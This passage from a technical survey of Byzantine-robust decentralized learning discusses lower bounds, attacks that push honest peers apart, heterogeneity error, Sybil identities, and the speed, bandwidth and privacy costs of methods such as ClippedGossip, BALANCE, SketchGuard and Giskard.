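The bound concerns the class of networks with at least a certain μ₂ and at most a certain b. Gaucher and colleagues prove that once 2b reaches μ₂, a given method fails on at least one network in the class. They do not prove that it fails on every one, so a guarantee that uses other properties of the network could cover some of the others.

For example, suppose the peers in a dumbbell know that the two at the ends of the bridge are honest and have no malicious neighbours. Those two could exchange models without a filter, and information would cross between the groups even if an attacker were elsewhere in one of them. The numbers μ₂ and b don't show where the attacker is, so a guarantee based only on them must cover the worst position.

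Methods can also work in practice where they have no guarantee. In the ClippedGossip test on a ring of five honest peers, training succeeded even though μ₂ was only 1.38 with unit weights and 2b was 4. But those peers had i.i.d. data, and the attackers did not imitate an honest group.

### Attacks that push honest peers apart

Two attacks exploit the same weakness as the proofs by working against agreement between honest peers. He and colleagues introduced the Dissensus attack, in which the attackers around peer i all send it the model

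xᵢ − ε Σ Wᵢₖ (xₖ − xᵢ) / δᵢ

The sum over the honest neighbours k gives the direction in which they would pull the peer, and δᵢ is the attackers' total weight. The attackers pull the opposite way. With ε = 1, they cancel the honest pull exactly under plain gossip, and with a larger ε they drive the peer away from its neighbours.

In the five-peer example, the honest models are at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 5, and all links have the same weight. The attacker sends −5.6 to the peer at 0 and 19.4 to the peer at 5, which cancels the influence of the other honest models on each. If it does the same to the other two peers, no honest peer moves.

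He et al. tested the Dissensus attack on a dumbbell network with attackers in both groups. As they raised the attackers' weight, the models trained with ClippedGossip got much worse. At high weights, the average of all honest models did worse than the averages within each group, a sign that the groups were training separate models that no longer combined well.

The Dissensus attack accounts only for its effect on the next round. If all peers within a group of the dumbbell agree, a peer away from the bridge has no disagreement with its honest neighbours for the attackers to amplify, so the attack can work only at the ends of the bridge.

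The Spectral Heterogeneity attack, by Gaucher and colleagues, adds to the disagreement that gossip removes most slowly, so its effect lasts. In the twelve-peer dumbbell, the slowest disagreement to shrink is the difference between the two groups. After ten rounds of plain gossip, about 71% of it remains, while differences among the peers away from the bridge have shrunk to less than a millionth of their original size.

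The attackers find this pattern by computing the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector of the Laplacian for μ₂. It assigns a number to every honest peer, and in a dumbbell these numbers are positive in one group and negative in the other. The attackers then push every honest peer, including those far from the bridge, further toward its own side. This requires knowing the whole honest network, which the standard threat model allows.

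Gaucher and colleagues compared CS₊, trimming, ClippedGossip and IOS on MNIST under both attacks, as well as under "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation. Each honest peer was linked to the 12 others in its group and to eight peers in the other group, so μ₂ was 16. Each honest peer had between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours. In this network the limit for any method is seven, while CS₊ is guaranteed to withstand three and trimming is guaranteed to withstand one.

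The Spectral Heterogeneity attack disrupted ClippedGossip, trimming and IOS more than Dissensus or "A Little Is Enough" did, while CS₊ held up well. ClippedGossip used its adaptive radius here, for which no proof exists. Gaucher and colleagues say Spectral Heterogeneity was strong because the task was easy, leaving the network's connectivity as the main obstacle. They conclude that the rules broke down in the order their theory predicts, although each MNIST result comes from a single run.

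They also ran all four rules on a plain averaging task in the same network, using six random seeds, with one group starting around +5 and the other around −5. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks on the network's structure could change the training loss without a matching change in test accuracy. So an attack can keep honest peers from reaching the best shared model while doing little visible harm to their predictions.

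### The error that more training can't remove

Even when attackers are few enough for a guarantee, some error remains if honest peers hold different data. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves this for training with a server, again by comparing two situations that look the same.

In an example with ten participants, at most two are malicious. Participants 1 and 2 report gradients consistent with the loss ½(x − 8)², and the other eight report gradients consistent with ½x².

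- Perhaps participants 1 and 2 are honest and have unusual data, while 9 and 10 are malicious. The honest losses then have their lowest average at x = 2.
- Perhaps participants 1 and 2 are the malicious ones. The honest losses then have their lowest average at x = 0.

The server receives the same gradients in both cases. Its safest choice is x = 1, where the average honest loss is 0.5 above the minimum in both cases. Any other choice does worse in one of them. Longer training and larger batches do not reduce this gap, because the malicious participants follow the procedure and lie only about their data. For the same reason, the argument also holds without a server.

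For losses with this curvature, the lower bound that Allouah and colleagues prove is

excess loss ≥ ⅛ × f/(n − 2f) × ζ²

where f is the number of attackers and n the number of participants. In the example, ζ² is 12 in the first case, and the formula gives 12/8 × 2/6 = 0.5. If participants 1 and 2 favoured 16 instead of 8, ζ² would be 48 and the unavoidable error would rise to 2.

When attackers are a small share δ of all participants, this error is of order δζ². Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound of that order for training with a server and gave a method that matches it. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that use only the output of a robust aggregation rule. The rule can return the same output for two problems with different minima, and the method then fails on at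 least one of them.

Some kinds of heterogeneity also lower the number of attackers that a server can withstand. The usual definition of ζ² requires a single upper bound on the variance of gradients at every x, and even some simple problems have no such bound. If one participant's loss is ½x² and another's is constant, their gradients are x and 0, and the variance x²/4 grows without limit. Allouah and colleagues therefore allow the variance to grow with the mean gradient ∇f_H, up to G² + B²‖∇f_H‖². They prove that a server can then withstand attackers only if they make up less than 1/(2 + B²) of all participants.

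With B = 0, this is the familiar limit of one half. In the example with the constant loss, B is 1 and the limit drops to a third. With B = 2, it would be a sixth. The limit falls because honest participants with nearly flat losses have little effect on where the minimum lies. If most honest participants have such losses, a few attackers can outweigh the other honest participants.

### How large the error is for a given set of models

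These bounds describe the worst case. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that depends on the models received. If at most t of n models are malicious, the recipient can compute the average of each subset of n − t models. When exactly t are malicious, one of these averages is the mean of the honest models, but the recipient can't tell which.

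In the five-peer example with the attacker at 1, leaving out one model at a time gives averages between 0.4 and 1.65. The midpoint, 1.025, is at most 0.625 from the honest mean, whichever model is malicious, and no other choice has a smaller worst-case error. If the fourth honest peer is at 0.6 instead of 5, the averages lie between 0.3 and 0.55, and the worst-case error drops to 0.125. The attacker sends the same number in both cases, so the difference comes from the honest data.

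However, the midpoint would be a poor aggregation rule, because an attacker at 300 would move it to 38.9 when the fourth honest peer is at 5. Cambus and colleagues therefore also require the result to stay within the range of the honest values for each parameter. They assume that fewer than a third of the participants are malicious and show that peers can achieve the same bounds without a server.

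### What methods without a server achieve

The best-known guarantee for ClippedGossip leaves an error of order δ_max ζ²/γ², measured as the squared gradient of the average honest loss. In a fully connected network, γ is 1 and the error has the same order as the lower bound for learning with a server. In sparser networks, the error can be far larger. The factor 1/γ² is about 58 for the torus in the ClippedGossip tests, where γ was 0.131, and about 4,200 for the dumbbell, where γ was 0.0154. The guarantee also requires δ_max to be at most of order γ², and a single attacker in the dumbbell would break this condition.

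He and colleagues call this expression a lower bound in the heading of one experiment, but their theorem shows only that ClippedGossip can do at least this well, not that every method must have an error this large. Gaucher and colleagues prove a bound with 1/γ instead of 1/γ² for their method, provided that peers gossip several times between gradient steps. They measure the attackers' influence by 2ρb/μ₂ rather than δ_max, so the two bounds can't be compared factor by factor.

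Karimireddy and colleagues show that the remaining error can also disappear if heterogeneity is mild or the model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data. All honest gradients are then zero at the optimum, so the honest participants no longer disagree there. This can't happen in the example with ten participants, because no single x minimizes both losses.

### Claims to withstand any number of attackers

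Guo and colleagues write that UBAR lets every honest peer train a correct model despite "an arbitrary number of faulty nodes". Bristle's threat model also allows an unlimited number of attackers. Both claims are consistent with the limits above because each depends on different assumptions or a more modest goal.

Guo and colleagues assume i.i.d. data, so a peer with enough samples can learn the whole task from them, and a model that does badly on those samples also does badly on the whole task. World 2 can't occur, so the two-worlds proof does not apply. UBAR also requires that the honest peers form a connected network and that each peer knows the share of its neighbours that are honest.

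Even so, the claim is stronger than the evidence, since at most half of all peers are malicious in the experiments. The rule also has a weakness when nearly all neighbours are attackers. If one of a peer's ten neighbours is honest and the peer correctly sets ρ to 0.1, it shortlists only the nearest model. An attacker can take that place by sending a slightly damaged copy of the peer's own model. The loss test can't reject the copy, because UBAR always uses at least one shortlisted model. Doing this once causes little harm, but the attacker can repeat it every round.

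A rule that lets a peer reject every model it receives can offer stronger protection. Suppose a peer has a trusted test set that never leaves its device, and it replaces its model only with one that scores at least as well on that set. Its score on the set can then never fall, however many of its neighbours are malicious. Bristle also relies on test scores of this kind, but it averages parameters class by class, and the average could score differently from the models it combines.

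This protects the peer's own training, which is a weaker goal than learning from all honest data. In the two-worlds setting, suppose A's peers have the digits 0 to 4. One link carries models trained on correctly labelled digits from 5 to 9, and the other carries models trained on wrong labels for those digits. Both sets of models may do equally well on 0 to 4. A's peers can use their test sets to protect their accuracy on 0 to 4, but not to tell which models classify 5 to 9 correctly.

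The peer also needs at least one honest source. Verbraeken and colleagues exclude eclipse attacks, in which an attacker takes over all of a peer's connections. Such a peer could still reject harmful models, but it would receive only what the attacker chose to send.

### What fake identities change

An attacker can easily create fake identities (Sybils), so a guarantee based on the share of malicious peers has little value in a network that anyone can join. If twelve honest peers are each connected to every other peer, the one-third limit allows five malicious peers, and one person can exceed that number by joining under six names.

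In the two-worlds proof, the attacker needs no Sybils (fake identities) because it invents an entire group behind its two links. Adding Sybils behind those links would give it no more power over A. Guarantees based on Byzantine weight are also unaffected by such Sybils, but they hold only if something else limits how many links attackers get to honest peers.

The Metropolis rule, which lowers the weight of each link as a peer gains neighbours, does not provide such a limit. Suppose s Sybils link to all twelve honest peers. Every link has weight 1/(12 + s), so b is s/(12 + s) and μ₂ is 12/(12 + s). The condition 2b < μ₂ still requires s < 6, as with unit weights, because the Sybils also reduce the weight of the honest links.

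Sybils can't outvote a peer that judges each model on a local test set, because the result doesn't depend on how many peers send models. They can still take up the peer's testing time and crowd out honest models. If the test set is small, they can also get bad models accepted by chance. Suppose a peer accepts any model that recognizes at least nine of its ten test samples of a class. A model that is right only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing. If Sybils send 30 such models whose errors are independent, about 4.5 will pass on average. A larger test set makes this less likely, but a peer with little data may not have the samples to spare.

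He et al. recommend adding random links to make a sparse network more robust. This works if enough of the new links connect to honest peers, because those links raise μ₂ and γ. In an open network full of Sybils, many of the new links would connect to attackers and raise b instead. Even a fully connected network has no guarantee once a third of the identities are malicious.

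## What does robustness cost in speed, communication and privacy?

A peer that guards against attacks uses less of what it receives, including some of what honest peers send, so training slows even when nobody attacks. In a test with i.i.d. data and only honest peers, Verbraeken and colleagues found that MOZI learned more slowly than the other rules because it gave less weight to honest models that had not yet trained enough to perform well. Attackers slow training further, and defending against them can also require more bandwidth and computation and reduce privacy.

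### How attackers reduce the benefit of averaging

A gradient computed on a small batch is noisy, with variance σ². If n honest peers average their gradients, the variance drops to σ²/n, which is why a hundred peers can learn faster than one. The harm that attackers can do, however, depends on how widely the honest gradients spread, not on how many honest peers there are. For a fully connected network, He and colleagues give the leading term in the number of rounds as

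σ²/ε² × (1/n + δ)

Here δ is the Byzantine weight and ε is the target for the average squared gradient, on top of the error that more training can't remove. With n = 100 and no attackers, the bracket is 0.01. With δ = 0.1 it is 0.11, which makes the term eleven times as large, about the same as with nine peers and no attackers. Adding honest peers barely helps if δ stays the same, since the bracket is still 0.101 with a thousand peers.

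The full rate has three more terms, ζ/ε^(3/2), σ^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and 1/ε, which don't depend on n or δ. They matter most when the target error ε is large. The table sets σ, ζ and all constants to 1, so only the ratios between its values are meaningful.

| Target ε | Rounds, no attackers | Rounds, δ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,664 | 2,664 | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 2.2 million | 12.2 million | 5.5 |
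| 0.000001 | 11 billion | 111 billion | 10 |

The elevenfold slowdown therefore applies only to very precise training. When the target is loose, the differences between peers' data add more rounds than the attackers do. The three extra terms also grow in a sparse network, because each is divided by the spectral gap γ or a power of it.

A server-based method by Karimireddy et al. has the same leading term. He et al. conclude that peers can do without the trusted server and lose little speed, but this comparison is for a fully connected network.

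### Momentum and the learning rate

With momentum, a peer follows a running average m of its gradients instead of the latest gradient g:

m ← (1 − a)m + a g

If a = 0.1 and the noise is independent from round to round, the noise in m has about 1/19 the variance of the noise in g (the ratio is a/(2 − a)), so attackers have much less noise to hide in. The peer stores one more vector but sends no extra messages, because peers still exchange only their models.

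He and colleagues point out that momentum also speeds up training when there are no attackers. It replaces the term σ/(γ^(1/2) ε^(3/2)) in the best earlier rate with σ^(2/3)/(γ^(2/3) ε^(4/3)). With σ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the two terms are equal at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.0001 the new term is about a third of the old one. The terms with ζ stay the same because momentum reduces only the noise.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (2023) analyses two methods whose error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor. A smaller learning rate lowers the floor, but the methods take longer to reach it.

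### One gossip round or many?

Peers can also gossip several times between gradient steps. Gaucher and colleagues give bounds for both choices. In their bounds, δ is 2ρb/μ₂ rather than the Byzantine weight b, where μ₂ measures the network's connectivity, and δ must stay below 1. For the clipping rule CS₊, δ = 0.2 means that b is a twentieth of μ₂.

With one gossip round per step, the error from heterogeneity is of order ζ²/(γ²(1 − δ)²). Using about 1/(γ(1 − δ)) rounds per step, up to logarithmic factors, reduces this to order δζ²/(γ(1 − δ)). The table shows the results for γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, ignoring constants. T is the number of gradient steps, and L is an upper bound on how quickly gradients change.

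| | One round per step | Many rounds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Communication per step | 1 | about 12.5 |
| Error from heterogeneity | 156 ζ² | 2.5 ζ² |
| Error from batch noise | 12.5 Lσ/√T | 1.8 Lσ/√T |

One round of gossip is guaranteed to remove only 8% of the variance among honest peers, so they can stay far apart, which gives attackers more room to interfere. Many rounds bring the honest peers close to agreement before the next gradient step separates them again, but also give attackers more chances to shift the honest average. The squared shift is at most 0.02 times the honest variance after one round, but can reach 12.5 times the variance over many. More gossip still gives better bounds overall because the variance is much smaller to begin with.

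The error from noise falls by a factor of seven, so peers need about a fiftieth as many gradient steps to bring it down to a given level. Each step takes 12.5 times the communication, so they would send a quarter as much in total. However, the logarithmic factors can cancel this saving. Under the guarantee, cutting the honest variance to a hundredth takes about 55 rounds per step, which makes the total slightly higher than with one round per step.

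These are upper bounds, and the one for a single round is probably loose when there are few attackers. That bound approaches 100ζ² as δ approaches zero, yet plain gossip without attackers can reach any target error. The ClippedGossip bound from He et al., which also uses one round per step, goes to zero as the Byzantine weight does. The real benefit of extra rounds may therefore be well below the 62-fold reduction in the table.

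### Correcting the pull of local data

Sparse networks are slow partly because local steps keep undoing the agreement between peers. The two peers in the BALANCE example have losses ½(x − 10)² and ½(x − 15)². At their best shared model, 12.5, their gradients are 2.5 and −2.5, so every local step pushes them apart.

*Exact Diffusion for Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2017) describes a method that learns to cancel this push. It treats "neighbours must have equal models" as a constraint and attaches a multiplier to it, a correction that keeps growing while the models differ. Peers alternate between a descent step on their models and an ascent step on the multipliers, known as dual ascent. In the example, the corrections settle at −2.5 and 2.5, and both peers can then stay at 12.5. (Gaucher and colleagues showed in 2024 that ClippedGossip can itself be understood as clipped gradient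 descent on such multipliers.)

Combining this method with a robust aggregation rule creates a new problem because the multipliers add up all past disagreement, including any error the attackers cause in each round. An error of 0.01 per round in the same direction adds up to 1 after a hundred rounds. *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* (Li, Cao and Song, 2026) limits this build-up by scaling the multiplier updates, a technique called scaled dual ascent. The paper's method, BRED, needs no server.

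BRED mainly shortens the early phase of training, when the sparse network keeps peers from getting the full benefit of averaging. For earlier Byzantine-robust methods based on gossip and gradient descent, the length of this phase grows as the inverse sixth power of the spectral gap. BRED reduces this to the inverse square when the Byzantine fraction is small. With a gap of 0.1, the length drops from a million to a hundred, ignoring constants.

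The condition that δ is small matters because the part of the early phase that attackers cause grows as δ² times the inverse sixth power of the gap. That factor is 10,000 for δ = 0.1 and the same gap. BRED-M, a version with momentum, lowers the sixth power to a fourth power and the factor to 100. Without momentum, BRED would need a δ of about 0.01 to reach 100.

### Acceleration with a server

Accelerated gradient methods use earlier steps to reach the optimum in fewer rounds. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) adapts these methods to withstand attackers by treating the output of a robust rule as a gradient with a small error and applying existing theory about such gradients. Its results assume a server and a strongly convex average loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped with some minimum curvature. Neural network losses are not strongly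 convex.

The number of rounds grows in proportion to κ for ordinary gradient descent and to √κ for the accelerated method, where κ is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its smallest. With κ = 100, acceleration cuts the number of rounds by about a factor of ten, and the error stays of the same order.

Acceleration lowers the share of Byzantine participants that the guarantee allows. In the worst case, this share is of order 1/κ for gradient descent and 1/κ^1.5 for the accelerated method, or 1% and 0.1% for κ = 100, ignoring constants. The reduction comes from errors that grow with the gradient, as happens when honest participants disagree more the further they are from the optimum. If the error has a fixed upper limit instead, acceleration is not fundamentally harder than gradient descent.

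Gaucher and colleagues also propose a method for servers that have a good approximation of the average honest loss. The server computes more per round, and the number of rounds depends on the difference in curvature between the approximation and the real loss, which can be far smaller than the curvature itself. Peers without a server would first have to reach approximate agreement through gossip, so neither proof applies to them directly.

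### Where Bristle's speed comes from

Verbraeken and colleagues report that, without attackers, Bristle needs 83% fewer iterations than state-of-the-art methods to reach 90% accuracy. This figure comes from a test of pre-training, not of Bristle's filter. In that test, which used i.i.d. data, the aggregation rules took about 180 iterations on average to reach 90% when they trained the whole network from scratch, and about 30 when they started with pre-trained layers. Reaching 70% took 55 iterations from scratch and four with pre-training. Plain averaging, the median, Krum, BRIDGE and MOZI all gained from pre-training, so it could give any of them most of this speedup.

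The test in which all rules had the pre-trained layers and each peer had data for four digits is a fairer measure of Bristle's filter. Without attackers, Bristle took 55 iterations to reach 90% accuracy and plain averaging took 65. Verbraeken and colleagues measured accuracy only every ten iterations, so this lead is no larger than the gap between two measurements. Still, the result suggests that the filter slows training only slightly, if at all, when every peer is honest.

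Bristle also uses less bandwidth because its peers exchange only the output layer. Each peer used about 300 KB per iteration with Bristle and about 3 MB with the other rules. Taking a median or plain average of output layers would save just as much.

The filter does add computation. Plain averaging took the least time per iteration, followed closely by the median, Krum and BRIDGE, which only sort parameters or measure distances. MOZI was slower because it tests models on data. Bristle was by far the slowest at first, since it scores every model it tests on every familiar class. With four familiar classes and ten test samples for each, 30 received models require 1,200 predictions per iteration. Since all peers share the frozen layers, a peer could run each sample through those layers once and reuse the result for every model's output layer.

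Bristle's running time hardly grew once a peer had more neighbours than the prioritizer's cap of 30. The cap reduces computation but not bandwidth, because the peer must receive a model before it can measure the distance to it.

### Screening models before downloading them

UBAR and BALANCE have the same drawback, and it is more serious for them because they compare whole models. A peer with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters receives 72 GB per round, including every model it then rejects. *Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) presents SketchGuard, in which peers compare short summaries and download full models only from neighbours that pass.

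The summary is called a sketch. A random rule assigns each parameter to one of 400 buckets and gives it a plus or minus sign, and the peer adds up the signed values in each bucket. The squared distance between two sketches is typically within about 9% of the squared distance between the models, so models that are close together have sketches that are close together. For a network with 833,967 parameters, the sketch is about one two-thousandth of the model's size.

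An attacker who knows how parameters are assigned to buckets and signs can change them without changing the sketch. For example, if two parameters share a bucket and a sign, adding 100 to one and subtracting 100 from the other leaves the sketch unchanged. SketchGuard therefore runs each round in a fixed order.

1. Each peer trains and sends its neighbours a hash of its model, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it.
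2. When the peers have exchanged all hashes, they draw a new random rule, compute their sketches and exchange those.
3. Each peer applies BALANCE's distance test to the sketches and downloads the models that pass.
4. It checks every downloaded model against the hash, the sketch and BALANCE's exact radius, then averages the models that pass all three checks.

If a model doesn't match its hash or its sketch, the peer bans whoever delivered it.

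Rangwala and colleagues tested what happens without these precautions. When attackers knew the rule in advance and peers trusted the sketches, the error rose to 98%. Checking the exact radius restored the accuracy, but peers then downloaded every malicious model, so they saved no communication. Without the ban, attackers could send forged sketches in every round, which caused 5,553 wasted downloads in a run. The ban reduced this to 159, one for each link to an attacker.

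With all the precautions in place, SketchGuard's test error stayed within 0.003 of BALANCE's on three image datasets with 50 peers, including one where each peer had a different person's handwriting. When 30% of peers were malicious and BALANCE rejected their models, peers received 30% less data than with BALANCE. They saved nothing when there was no attack, or under the "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation attacks, whose malicious models BALANCE accepted. The saving depends almost entirely on the share of models that the filter rejects, so a filter that wrongly rejects honest peers with unusual data would also save bandwidth. The saving can't exceed half if most neighbours are honest and pass the filter.

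The effect on time depends on the network. On simulated links between slow edge devices and fast cloud machines, a round under attack took 26% less time than with BALANCE. Without an attack, it took 21% more, because peers must wait for each other's hashes and sketches.

The hashes also let a peer safely download a neighbour's model from a third peer that has a copy, so a slow device doesn't have to upload it repeatedly. With these relays, the round time under attack fell to 0.61 times BALANCE's. In a network where each cloud machine was linked to all the others, relays alone cut it to 0.19 times BALANCE's, and screening alone to 0.82 times. Sending parameters as 8-bit numbers also saved more bandwidth than screening. It cut BALANCE's traffic to a quarter, and adding screening reduced it to 0.17 times the original.

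SketchGuard needs about four to five times as much computation as BALANCE in most of the measured cases, but this computation takes less than 1.7% of the round time on a 50 Mbit/s connection. In the example with 299 neighbours, using SketchGuard instead of BALANCE increases the estimated computing time from 25 to 89 seconds but shortens the whole round from 191 to 95 minutes.

Screening doesn't fix weaknesses in the filter. Attackers raised BALANCE's error to 90% by placing their models at 0.95 times its radius. Rangwala and colleagues used a starting radius of twice the norm of the peer's own model, much wider than the 30% of the norm that Fang, Zhang and colleagues used. With a radius of half the norm, the same attack produced an error of 34%, compared with about 29% when BALANCE rejected the malicious models.

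### Filters need to see individual models

A neighbour that receives a peer's model can try to infer whether a certain record was in the training data, or even reconstruct some of the data. Plain gossip has this problem too, but peers can address it with secure aggregation, which lets them compute the sum needed for an average without revealing their individual models. A filter has to compare or test each model separately. For this reason, Ghavamipour and colleagues list Krum, the median, BRIDGE and MOZI as rules that don't protect privacy. A neighbour could also use Bristle's class-by-class scores to infer which digits the sender has probably trained on.

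Peers could instead add random noise to their models before sending them. This makes honest models differ more, so attackers can deviate further without standing out. In He and colleagues' leading term for the number of rounds, noise that raises σ² tenfold also raises the number of rounds tenfold, which multiplies the elevenfold increase for δ = 0.1.

Ghavamipour and colleagues' method, SecureDL, filters peers' updates by direction without revealing them. Each peer splits its update into random-looking shares, and the peers compute on these shares together, so each sees only the final aggregate. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, object that every peer must communicate with every other, that this kind of filtering has no formal guarantee of robustness, and that the aggregate can still leak information.

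### Finding a median by counting

Giskard, the system that Touat and colleagues propose, computes the coordinate-wise median from yes-or-no answers. For each parameter, it repeatedly announces a threshold, counts how many participants have a value at or below it, and halves the range in which the median can lie. If five participants have the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 5, and the starting range is −8 to 8, thresholds of 0, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 give counts of 1, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The median is the third value, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

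In Giskard, participants split each answer into secret shares and send them to a small committee, which checks that the hidden answer is 0 or 1, so a malicious participant can change a count by at most one. The committees add up the shares and pass the totals up a tree. The committee at the top adds noise and reveals only the noisy count. Giskard tolerates malicious participants if they make up less than a quarter of the network.

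Adding noise once, after the counting, lowers accuracy much less than adding it to every update. Touat and colleagues compared the two with 11,850 simulated participants, 24% of them malicious. Under one strong attack, Giskard, which adds noise once, reached 63% accuracy. With noise in every update, the median reached 10% and CAF, a more elaborate robust rule, reached 16%. These figures are for a privacy budget of 100, which guarantees almost no privacy because it lets one participant's data change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰. Against attackers that flipped signs, Giskard stayed near 91% with a budget of 10, about 56 percentage points ahead, but even that budget allows a factor of about 22,000.

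Giskard performs worse on non-i.i.d. data because it relies on the median. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, under the more harmful of two attacks by 25 of 100 participants, without privacy noise.

| Dirichlet α | MNIST, Giskard's median | MNIST, CAF | CIFAR-10, Giskard's median | CIFAR-10, CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 99 | 48 | 70 |
| 1 | 96 | 99 | 21 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 98 | 17 | 44 |
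| 0.1 | 18 | 97 | 11 | 29 |

The attackers in this test could see all honest updates, which Giskard would hide, so real attacks might do less harm. CAF works much better when peers hold different data, but Touat and colleagues consider it to require too much computation to run on hidden values. Testing models on each peer's own data, as Bristle does, would also be hard to add to Giskard, because Giskard produces one shared result from simple counts.

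The largest obstacle is traffic. With a million participants, 1% of them malicious, Giskard needs up to 722 times less communication per participant than a design in which one committee does all the work. But with 10% malicious, Touat and colleagues estimate that the busiest participant would still send and receive 392 GB in a network of a thousand, and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. Transferring 392 GB takes about 52 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. These amounts are for computing the median of a single parameter, and traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For the 117,706-parameter model in Basil's CIFAR-10 tests, the busiest of a thousand participants would transfer about 46 million GB per training round. The accuracy tests avoided this traffic by running the same calculations on unencrypted data.
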